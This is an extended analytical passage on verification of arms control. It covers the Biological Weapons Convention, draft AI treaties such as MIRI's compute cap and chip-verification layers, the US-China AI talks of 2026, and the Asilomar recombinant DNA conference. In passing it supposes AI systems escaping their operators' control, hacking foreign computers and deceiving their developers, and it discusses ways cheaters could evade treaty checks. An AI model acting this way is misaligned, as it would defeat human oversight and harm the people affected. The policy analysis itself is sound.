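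In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident and raised the matter in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the plant, and some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

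In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits ended within a few years, after disputes over access to Russian military laboratories and Western drug companies. Outside inspectors have never seen the main Russian military sites.

### Why inspectors can't count germs

Bacteria reproduce, so there is no biological equivalent of a significant quantity. Ten doublings turn one gram into about a kilogram, and some species can double in half an hour when they have enough food. A laboratory could destroy its stock the day before an inspection and grow it again from a hidden vial. Tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Screening orders for synthetic DNA doesn't help when a state already has the germ.

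Inspectors can still look for equipment and supplies that don't fit a site's stated purpose. A vaccine plant has little need for machines that fill bombs, or for a chamber to test how a mist of germs spreads. In Iraq after 1991, UN inspectors found that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals could have used only a tiny fraction of this, and Iraq could not explain what had happened to about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, under pressure over these figures, it admitted that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors can sometimes detect a biological programme, but those in Iraq had powers that no state has accepted except after losing a war.

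From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to check compliance with the treaty. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to some of them, and faced investigation if another member suspected a violation. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The United States argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and of its defences against biological attack.

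The American argument was partly right, because a few announced visits a year would probably have missed Biopreparat, and a clean result could have given false assurance, as a weak audit does. But inspections can deter violations without catching every one. Supporters of the protocol could answer that even unreliable visits would force a cheating state to maintain a convincing cover at every declared site, and that each additional person who knows the secret might defect. Without the protocol, discovering violations still depends on spies, defectors and accidents.

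### The state of the biological talks in 2026

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) defends the record of the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, though many observers feared they would. The treaty probably helped by making them illegitimate, although their poor military value must also have contributed.

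Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. By the end of its August 2026 session, members had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last five working days are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and it is due to report to a conference of all members in 2027.

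The percentage overstates the progress made. The nearly finished text on verification covers only what future discussions of verification might include, so adopting it would not authorize any inspections. Members can also withdraw their agreement to individual paragraphs if the whole document fails. In August some delegations objected in the formal session to wording they had already accepted in informal talks.

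CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) explains that members disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding or some could be voluntary. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in September that his country wants a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Interfax. Yet Russia and Iran are the two countries that have raised objections in recent sessions. A government that demands a strong treaty others will certainly reject can appear to support verification without having to accept it, though it may also be sincere.

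Trade is another obstacle. Poorer members of the Biological Weapons Convention want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could help someone make a weapon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). NPT members similarly accept limits in return for technology. But nuclear suppliers can ask for safeguards on what they sell, while the biological convention has no inspectors to provide them.

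Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk about working instead through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. It could cover investigations of alleged attacks, though these can begin only after someone has apparently used a weapon. The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for such investigations. In October, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked him to review its rules, which date from 1990, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

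## Proposals for an international agreement on AI

Most countries have given up the weapons that the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties limit, but almost every government wants more AI. Proposals for an AI agreement therefore differ mainly in how much development governments would have to give up. The mildest would have governments warn each other about accidents, and the strictest would stop the training of more capable models everywhere, possibly for decades.

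### From incident alerts to an international agency

An alert system would require the least of governments, and it is easy to accept because it limits nothing. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and began breaking into computers abroad, the government of the country it came from would tell the others, so that they did not mistake the break-ins for a deliberate attack. Governments already have a similar agreement for nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union took almost three days to admit the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report such accidents promptly. But a government can report only the AI incidents it knows about, and OpenAI did not disclose its part in the attack on Hugging Face until ten days after the break-in.

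Shared testing standards are a slightly more ambitious proposal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would let each country's officials interpret the other's results. They could also reveal secrets, because a good test of hacking skill shows what its designers think a skilled attacker would do. Governments will probably find it easier to share tests for problems that help nobody, such as models that deceive their own developers.

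Red lines are bans on particular uses or abilities, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or building a model that can copy itself without permission. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Governments are about to miss that deadline. Bans on uses are easier to write than bans on abilities, because somebody has to decide to connect a model to a missile, while a developer may not discover that a model can copy itself until after training it.

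An international agency could check whether countries observe such limits. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposes an AI Audit Authority that would establish how large the leading models are and when they cross agreed thresholds of ability. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, expressed support in 2023 for an AI body similar to the IAEA. Suleyman's authority would mainly find facts and, like the IAEA, would rely on others to punish violations. But the IAEA can measure plutonium, and an AI agency would need something comparable to measure. The IAEA was founded in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so an AI agency could also start work before governments agreed on any limits.

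### A draft ban on large training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on training the most powerful models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods.

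Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system. The draft therefore limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, which inspectors can estimate in advance. Developers could train models freely up to 10²² operations. The table gives the rules above that threshold and how long each amount of training takes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Operations | Rule for anything larger | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 5,000 H100s |
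|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 1.4 hours |
| 10²³ | Banned, if it is further training of a model older than the treaty | 6 months | 14 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Banned for any model | 5 years | 6 days |

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the table uses 40% of full speed. At that rate, 16 H100s do about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would take 158 million seconds, or five years, to do 10²⁴ operations. A group of 5,000 chips would take about six days.

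The limit is strict enough to rule out training a new model with as much computation as DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The technical body that runs the treaty could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft concentrates on clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because someone with only 16 chips could hardly train a banned model from scratch. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Each country would also register the chips' type, number and location, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified that it had been destroyed.

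Someone could cheat by spreading the work over many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 would need 18 days for 10²⁴ operations if they ran as efficiently as a single cluster. They probably wouldn't, because training requires chips to exchange a lot of data and ordinary internet connections are slow. The draft also counts any chips that work together over a network as one cluster. The limit on retraining older models looks weaker, because a single group of 16 chips could reach it in six months.

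Before a training run of more than 10²² operations, a developer would have to hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take data away, but inspectors from each country would still see how the other country's companies train their models. The draft limits this exposure somewhat by allowing only methods on an approved list, which would presumably contain few secrets.

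The United States and China would also be the first members of the treaty's executive council, where each could veto decisions. Other countries could join later only if both agreed. Scher and colleagues defend the two countries' special role on the grounds that they lead in AI. Taiwan is a difficulty because the treaty would have to cover its chip factories and China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects its nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

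Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in a few known places should deter cheating, because the chips would be easier to disable. But a government that feared an attack could see the register as a list of targets. Iran already says that IAEA inspections serve as cover for strikes on its nuclear sites.

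### How a fixed limit wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would be 27 times lower after three years, so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²². Sixteen H100s could train it in 68 days instead of five years. After a little over four years, the number would fall below 10²², and a developer could train the model without telling anyone.

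The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but after three years the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. A few years later the treaty would have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which would take nearly two years at the usual rate of progress.

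The treaty might slow this trend by itself. The estimate comes from years when companies could test new ideas in large experiments, many of which would need approval or be illegal under the treaty. But nobody knows how much of the progress depends on large experiments, and a limit that failed without anyone noticing would be dangerous.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or undermine the treaty's checks. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and want to keep the ban narrow. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them and offer them ways to report violations. This part of the draft comes closest to the surveillance Suleyman fears. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because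 a company or government that controlled superintelligence would have unrivalled power.

The draft would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that these are not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues made that assumption in 2025 and acknowledged that, if it proved wrong, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how developers train them. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later was not a catastrophe, but it makes the assumption harder to rely on.

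### Checking whether countries comply

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues examine how countries could check each other's compliance. They describe six layers of checks. One is built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people.

Several useful checks need no new technology. Inspectors can count chips and compare their serial numbers with manufacturers' records, which is feasible because so few companies make the chips. Accounting for the chips that already exist would be harder. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by enough chips to fill more than 250 clusters of 5,000 H100s. China would declare its chips under a treaty, but the United States has no figure precise enough to confirm that the declaration was complete.

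Electricity use can reveal large sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 5,000 of them need up to 3.5 megawatts before cooling. A frontier data centre with hundreds of thousands needs a substation and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But 3.5 megawatts is also an ordinary load for a factory, and 16 chips draw about as much as an electric shower. Power records can therefore help inspectors decide where to look, but inspectors can't use them to tell what the chips are doing.

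Inspectors on site can see more, and they could start as soon as governments let them in. Scher and colleagues expect them to need continuous physical access to the chips at first. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are also possible now and are the most likely way to discover an undeclared site. They work best where people can speak without risking prison. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a senior scientist defected.

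It is much harder to find out what a chip is computing without learning its owner's secrets. One method is for a data centre to record its training in segments and for inspectors to rerun a random selection on a computer that both sides trust. If 5% of the segments have false records, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. But different chips can round numbers differently, so repeated calculations don't always match exactly, and inspectors have to distinguish these small differences from fraud. They also need equipment that neither side has tampered with, and each would suspect a device that the other built.

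Devices on the network cables could help distinguish training from ordinary use, because machines exchange data more heavily and steadily during training. These devices must also report the pattern of traffic without copying the data. Engineers have most of the components, but they would need years to build a system and have experts try to break it.

The most convenient check would be a chip that keeps a signed record of its own work. Some Nvidia chips can already prove to a distant customer which software they are running. That feature protects the customer from a dishonest data-centre operator, but checks under a treaty would have to withstand a government that owned the chip and could take it apart in a laboratory. Scher and colleagues describe such remote checks as at an early stage and point out that an owner could refuse to install the necessary update. Chips with stronger protection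 would take years to design, and the old ones would stay in use.

Several imperfect checks together could still be effective. If each of the six checks had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it 1 time in 64. But a cheat who hid a whole data centre would avoid the three checks that depend on access to the chips. Only the three that rely on people would remain, and the chance of escaping detection would rise to 1 in 8.

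### What governments have agreed

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it the day it opened. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but lets each government choose how to apply those principles to private companies. It doesn't limit how powerful a model may be or cover national defence, and countries may exempt activities that protect national security.

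In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence about AI, and a yearly dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. The panel cannot tell governments what to do, and neither body can inspect a company. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", the American broadcaster VOA reports.

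China and the United States are also gathering partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an opinion article, reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 members, now has 37. The American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration about supply chains, has 26 signatories. Members of one bloc can still work with the other power. Within days of signing a new Pax Silica declaration in November, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety.

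Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval, for longer than any other AI danger. Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. A review conference in 2021 sent the subject back to experts after opposition from Russia, the United States and others, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The next review conference, in November 2026, went slightly further.

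Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On 21 November the members agreed instead to spend two years developing an "instrument". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts who write it will also recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, who founded the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, complained that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

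In 1995, members of the same convention banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. These lasers offered armies little that ordinary weapons did not, but autonomous drones are already valuable in war, and the countries that lead in building them would lose much more from a ban.

A large majority of states could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee called for negotiations. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable without binding the armies most likely to use them.

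### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping reached their clearest written agreement on AI in Washington in September. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where China writes "AI". Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. They held the first session that month and planned another by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

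The texts leave most of the details unsettled. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. Bessent has said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These are sensible subjects to start with, because neither government benefits if a model helps a terrorist group.

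Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's written account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to communicate more about safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account records no promise by either side. It also does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the one planned for November took place.

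American officials claimed much more in public remarks the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the understanding on military decisions.

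Bessent described the military understanding as covering first "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only something as large as a missile strike on a city. The narrower wording would fit better with American policy, since the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

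An earlier written commitment was narrower. According to the White House's account of their November 2024 meeting, Xi and President Biden both affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no means of verification either, but people can at least quote it if a government changes its mind.

### Could rivals agree to more?

Rivalry is the most obvious obstacle. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a leader doesn't "open it up" to others. A limit on training would freeze or erase that lead, and inspections would show China how American companies got it. China might also see a limit on computing power as another way to hold it back, because the United States restricted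 Chinese access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

AI's military value and dual use make the problem worse. A model that finds flaws in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's, and the same data centre can serve both a hospital and an army. The Chemical Weapons Convention manages dual use, but most armies had little interest in the weapons it bans, whereas they do want AI.

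The case for agreement depends on a danger that threatens the winner as well. A nuclear bomb works for whoever builds it, but an AI that escapes control could harm its own builders first. Suppose winning the race is worth V to a country, losing control would cost it D, and the chance of losing control is d. If the race stops when this country stops, racing is worthwhile on average only when

(1 − d) × V > d × D, which is the same as d < V ÷ (V + D)

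If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, racing is not worth the risk once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If that figure is right and extinction is much more than nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a bad bet even for the country that wins.

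But the formula assumes that the rival stops too. If it continues, the disaster can happen anyway, and the country that stopped has only given up its chance of winning. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The leaders also have to believe in the danger. If one thinks d is 20% and the other thinks it is 1%, the second will keep racing and the first may feel forced to follow. A leader can also believe that his own engineers will keep control and only the rival's are careless. Bessent came close to this when he said American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

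There are signs that fear is beginning to matter. Before the September summit, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two months later he said that it "may be too super" and announced guardrails. He has also promised never to slow down, so although his rhetoric has shifted somewhat, there is little sign yet that he is more willing to sign an agreement. American politics may change faster than he does. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and one of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A treaty would still need the support of the president and two-thirds of the Senate.

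A ban like MIRI's is therefore very unlikely in the next few years unless a serious accident changes both governments' estimates of the danger. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist and propose building up to the full treaty in stages. Cold War arms control developed this way. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. By then both had satellites that could count the other's launchers.

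AI has no equivalent of those satellites yet. If an accident persuaded both governments to accept limits next year, they could count chips and send inspectors to known data centres, but they would lack chips that reliably report their own use and a proven way to check training without exposing secrets. Governments could fund the development of both now without agreeing to any limit. Each year they wait adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

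## The Asilomar conference and scientists who limit their own research

Governments may need years to agree on limits for a technology, but a scientist who becomes worried about her own experiment can stop it the same afternoon. The argument for making practitioners the main critics of their own work has three premises:

1. The people who build a technology see its dangers before anyone else does.
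2. They can still change it cheaply, because nobody depends on it yet.
3. Their colleagues listen to them more than to outsiders.

If all three premises are true, society should rely on practitioners as its primary critics, but each has a weakness. Builders tend to look for the dangers they understand, so a biologist will think of a leaking flask before she thinks of a weapon. A change that requires little sacrifice from society may require the builder to give up a discovery or a fortune. Colleagues' disapproval deters only people who want their colleagues' respect. The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A laboratory's neighbours may disagree with its scientists about which risks are worth taking, and the scientists don't gain the right to accept a danger on their neighbours' behalf by seeing it first.

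Suleyman's claim that "credible critics must become practitioners" is stronger still. According to Mitcham and Fuchs, he thinks critics too often fall into a "pessimism-aversion trap", his term for avoiding frightening conclusions. Taken literally, his rule would disqualify most of the people a technology could hurt. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that critics need to know enough to say what should change. The usual evidence for it comes from genetics in the 1970s.

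### From a phone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also considered putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson, who in 1975 became head of the main American funder of medical research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg then asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn.

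Pollack's call closely fits the argument for practitioner-led criticism. He knew what the virus could do, he objected before the experiment took place, and Berg listened to him. But one call could not settle what other laboratories should do, and the work soon became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different organisms stick together, forming recombinant DNA. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

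In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile research. They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who were leading the new work, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

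Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No law required them to. The moratorium was easier to observe because it lasted only seven months and did not affect most genetics research.

### The meeting of February 1975

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists had very little data for judging the danger, because they had paused the experiments that could have supplied it. Watson had changed his mind and wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was the only member of his working group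 who insisted on stricter rules for animal viruses.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, made agreement easier by championing the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Fear also helped, because on the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and government agencies the scientists might face. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the panel had warned that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead.

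The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. Around noon the next day, participants approved it by a show of hands, with four or five against, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording.

The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. It recommends both physical barriers, which keep organisms in the laboratory, and biological ones, which stop them from thriving outside it.

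| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Physical barriers | Biological barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joins DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joins DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates spray | Existing strains, until safer ones are available |
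| Moderate | Puts DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Could create an organism that causes severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Strains that have passed rigorous tests |

Some experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from very dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that might make something harmful.

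### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed in July 1976 and set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria until only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

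A litre of dense culture holds roughly 10¹² bacteria. If someone poured a litre of an EK2 strain down the sink, about 10,000 would survive. If the laboratory's physical barriers instead let out only one bacterium in a million, a million would escape, and the chance that even one survived would be about 1%. The strain and the physical barriers therefore protect much better together than either does alone, provided they fail independently. They might not, because a careless worker who breaks the rules about waste might also pick up the wrong strain.

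The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then scientists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and concludes that the colleagues who had seen no risk were right.

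The safety record stayed clean after the rules were relaxed, so most of the feared danger was probably never there. Nobody could have known that in 1975. If the rules had stayed strict, a clean record could also have meant that they were working. Because the participants expected to learn more and asked for regular reassessment, their mistaken estimate of the risk inconvenienced biologists for a few years instead of leading to a permanent ban.

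### Why the restraint held

Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other. A scientist who broke the moratorium would also have found it hard to benefit in secret, since researchers get credit for a discovery only by publishing it. Once there were guidelines, the NIH, which funded the vast majority of American projects, could enforce them by withholding money. The threat of legislation gave scientists another reason to comply.

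There was also little commercial money in the field yet. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. The inventors were Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Cobb thinks that if the patent had become known in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. If the scientists had given their warning a few years later, they would have had to persuade investors as well as curious colleagues.

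### Ethics, weapons and public consent

The meeting's critics mostly object to what it left off the agenda and who was absent. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that its legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation more than any particular rule. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha call the meeting a poor model for democracies. They say the scientists narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, mainly accidental escapes, and so decided what everyone else could discuss. The meeting explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity, and it didn't consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later caused decades of conflict over genetically modified crops.

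The omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight. The Biological Weapons Convention was about to take effect, and many people thought it had dealt with the problem. But the Soviet Union had begun its secret weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Safety rules for honest laboratories could do nothing about that programme, but an open discussion of how a hostile government might use the technique could have drawn attention to the treaty's lack of inspectors.

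The public had no vote either. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the group Science for the People. The signatories, who included molecular biologists, wanted to extend the moratorium until the public could take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

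Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon demanded a say. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory there, the city council held noisy public hearings. It asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the pause. It also appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to hear both sides. In January 1977 the panel recommended letting the research proceed with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council wrote the recommendations into law the next month. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the law also covered laboratories without federal money.

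The Cambridge panel weakens the case for leaving such decisions to the scientists who do the work, because people outside the field reached a reasonable decision in only a few months. It also reflects well on the scientists, since their rules remained largely intact after hostile questioning.

In 2004 Berg replied to the critics that gene therapy, modified crops and similar issues had still been far off, while laboratories were already planning experiments that might harm people. He argued that three days were barely enough to discuss those experiments, and that the other issues could wait until they were closer. He also thought the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm against their own interests and let reporters watch. This is a fair defence of a short meeting's agenda, but it is less convincing about weapons, since the Soviet programme already existed, or about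 consent, since the people of Cambridge had to demand a hearing for themselves.

Berg did not think the Asilomar model would work as well again. In 1975, opponents had not had time to organise, and almost everyone at the conference wanted the research to continue in some form. He thought a similar meeting on embryonic stem cells or human gene editing would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation", because people disagreed about basic values and many had money at stake. Money is an even larger obstacle for people whose employer sells the technology, such as the Boeing engineers who certified aircraft for the regulator or AI company staff who criticise their own work.

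### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Human germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations can inherit. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, made it a practical possibility after 2012. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, called for a worldwide moratorium on making such changes. American, British and Chinese scientific academies organised a summit in Washington that December, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Editor’s Journal*. The summit's organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

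In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who had trained in the United States, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. Several American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy, and some had advised him against it, but none had alerted the public. This fits the argument that practitioners see dangers first, but these practitioners treated the danger as a private matter between colleagues.

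The conditions that had helped in 1975 were mostly missing. Many laboratories could use CRISPR, and Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, so no funder could stop him. He also seems to have expected fame, which made the prospect of publicity an incentive. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which probably gives the next scientist a stronger reason to hesitate than the 2015 statement did.

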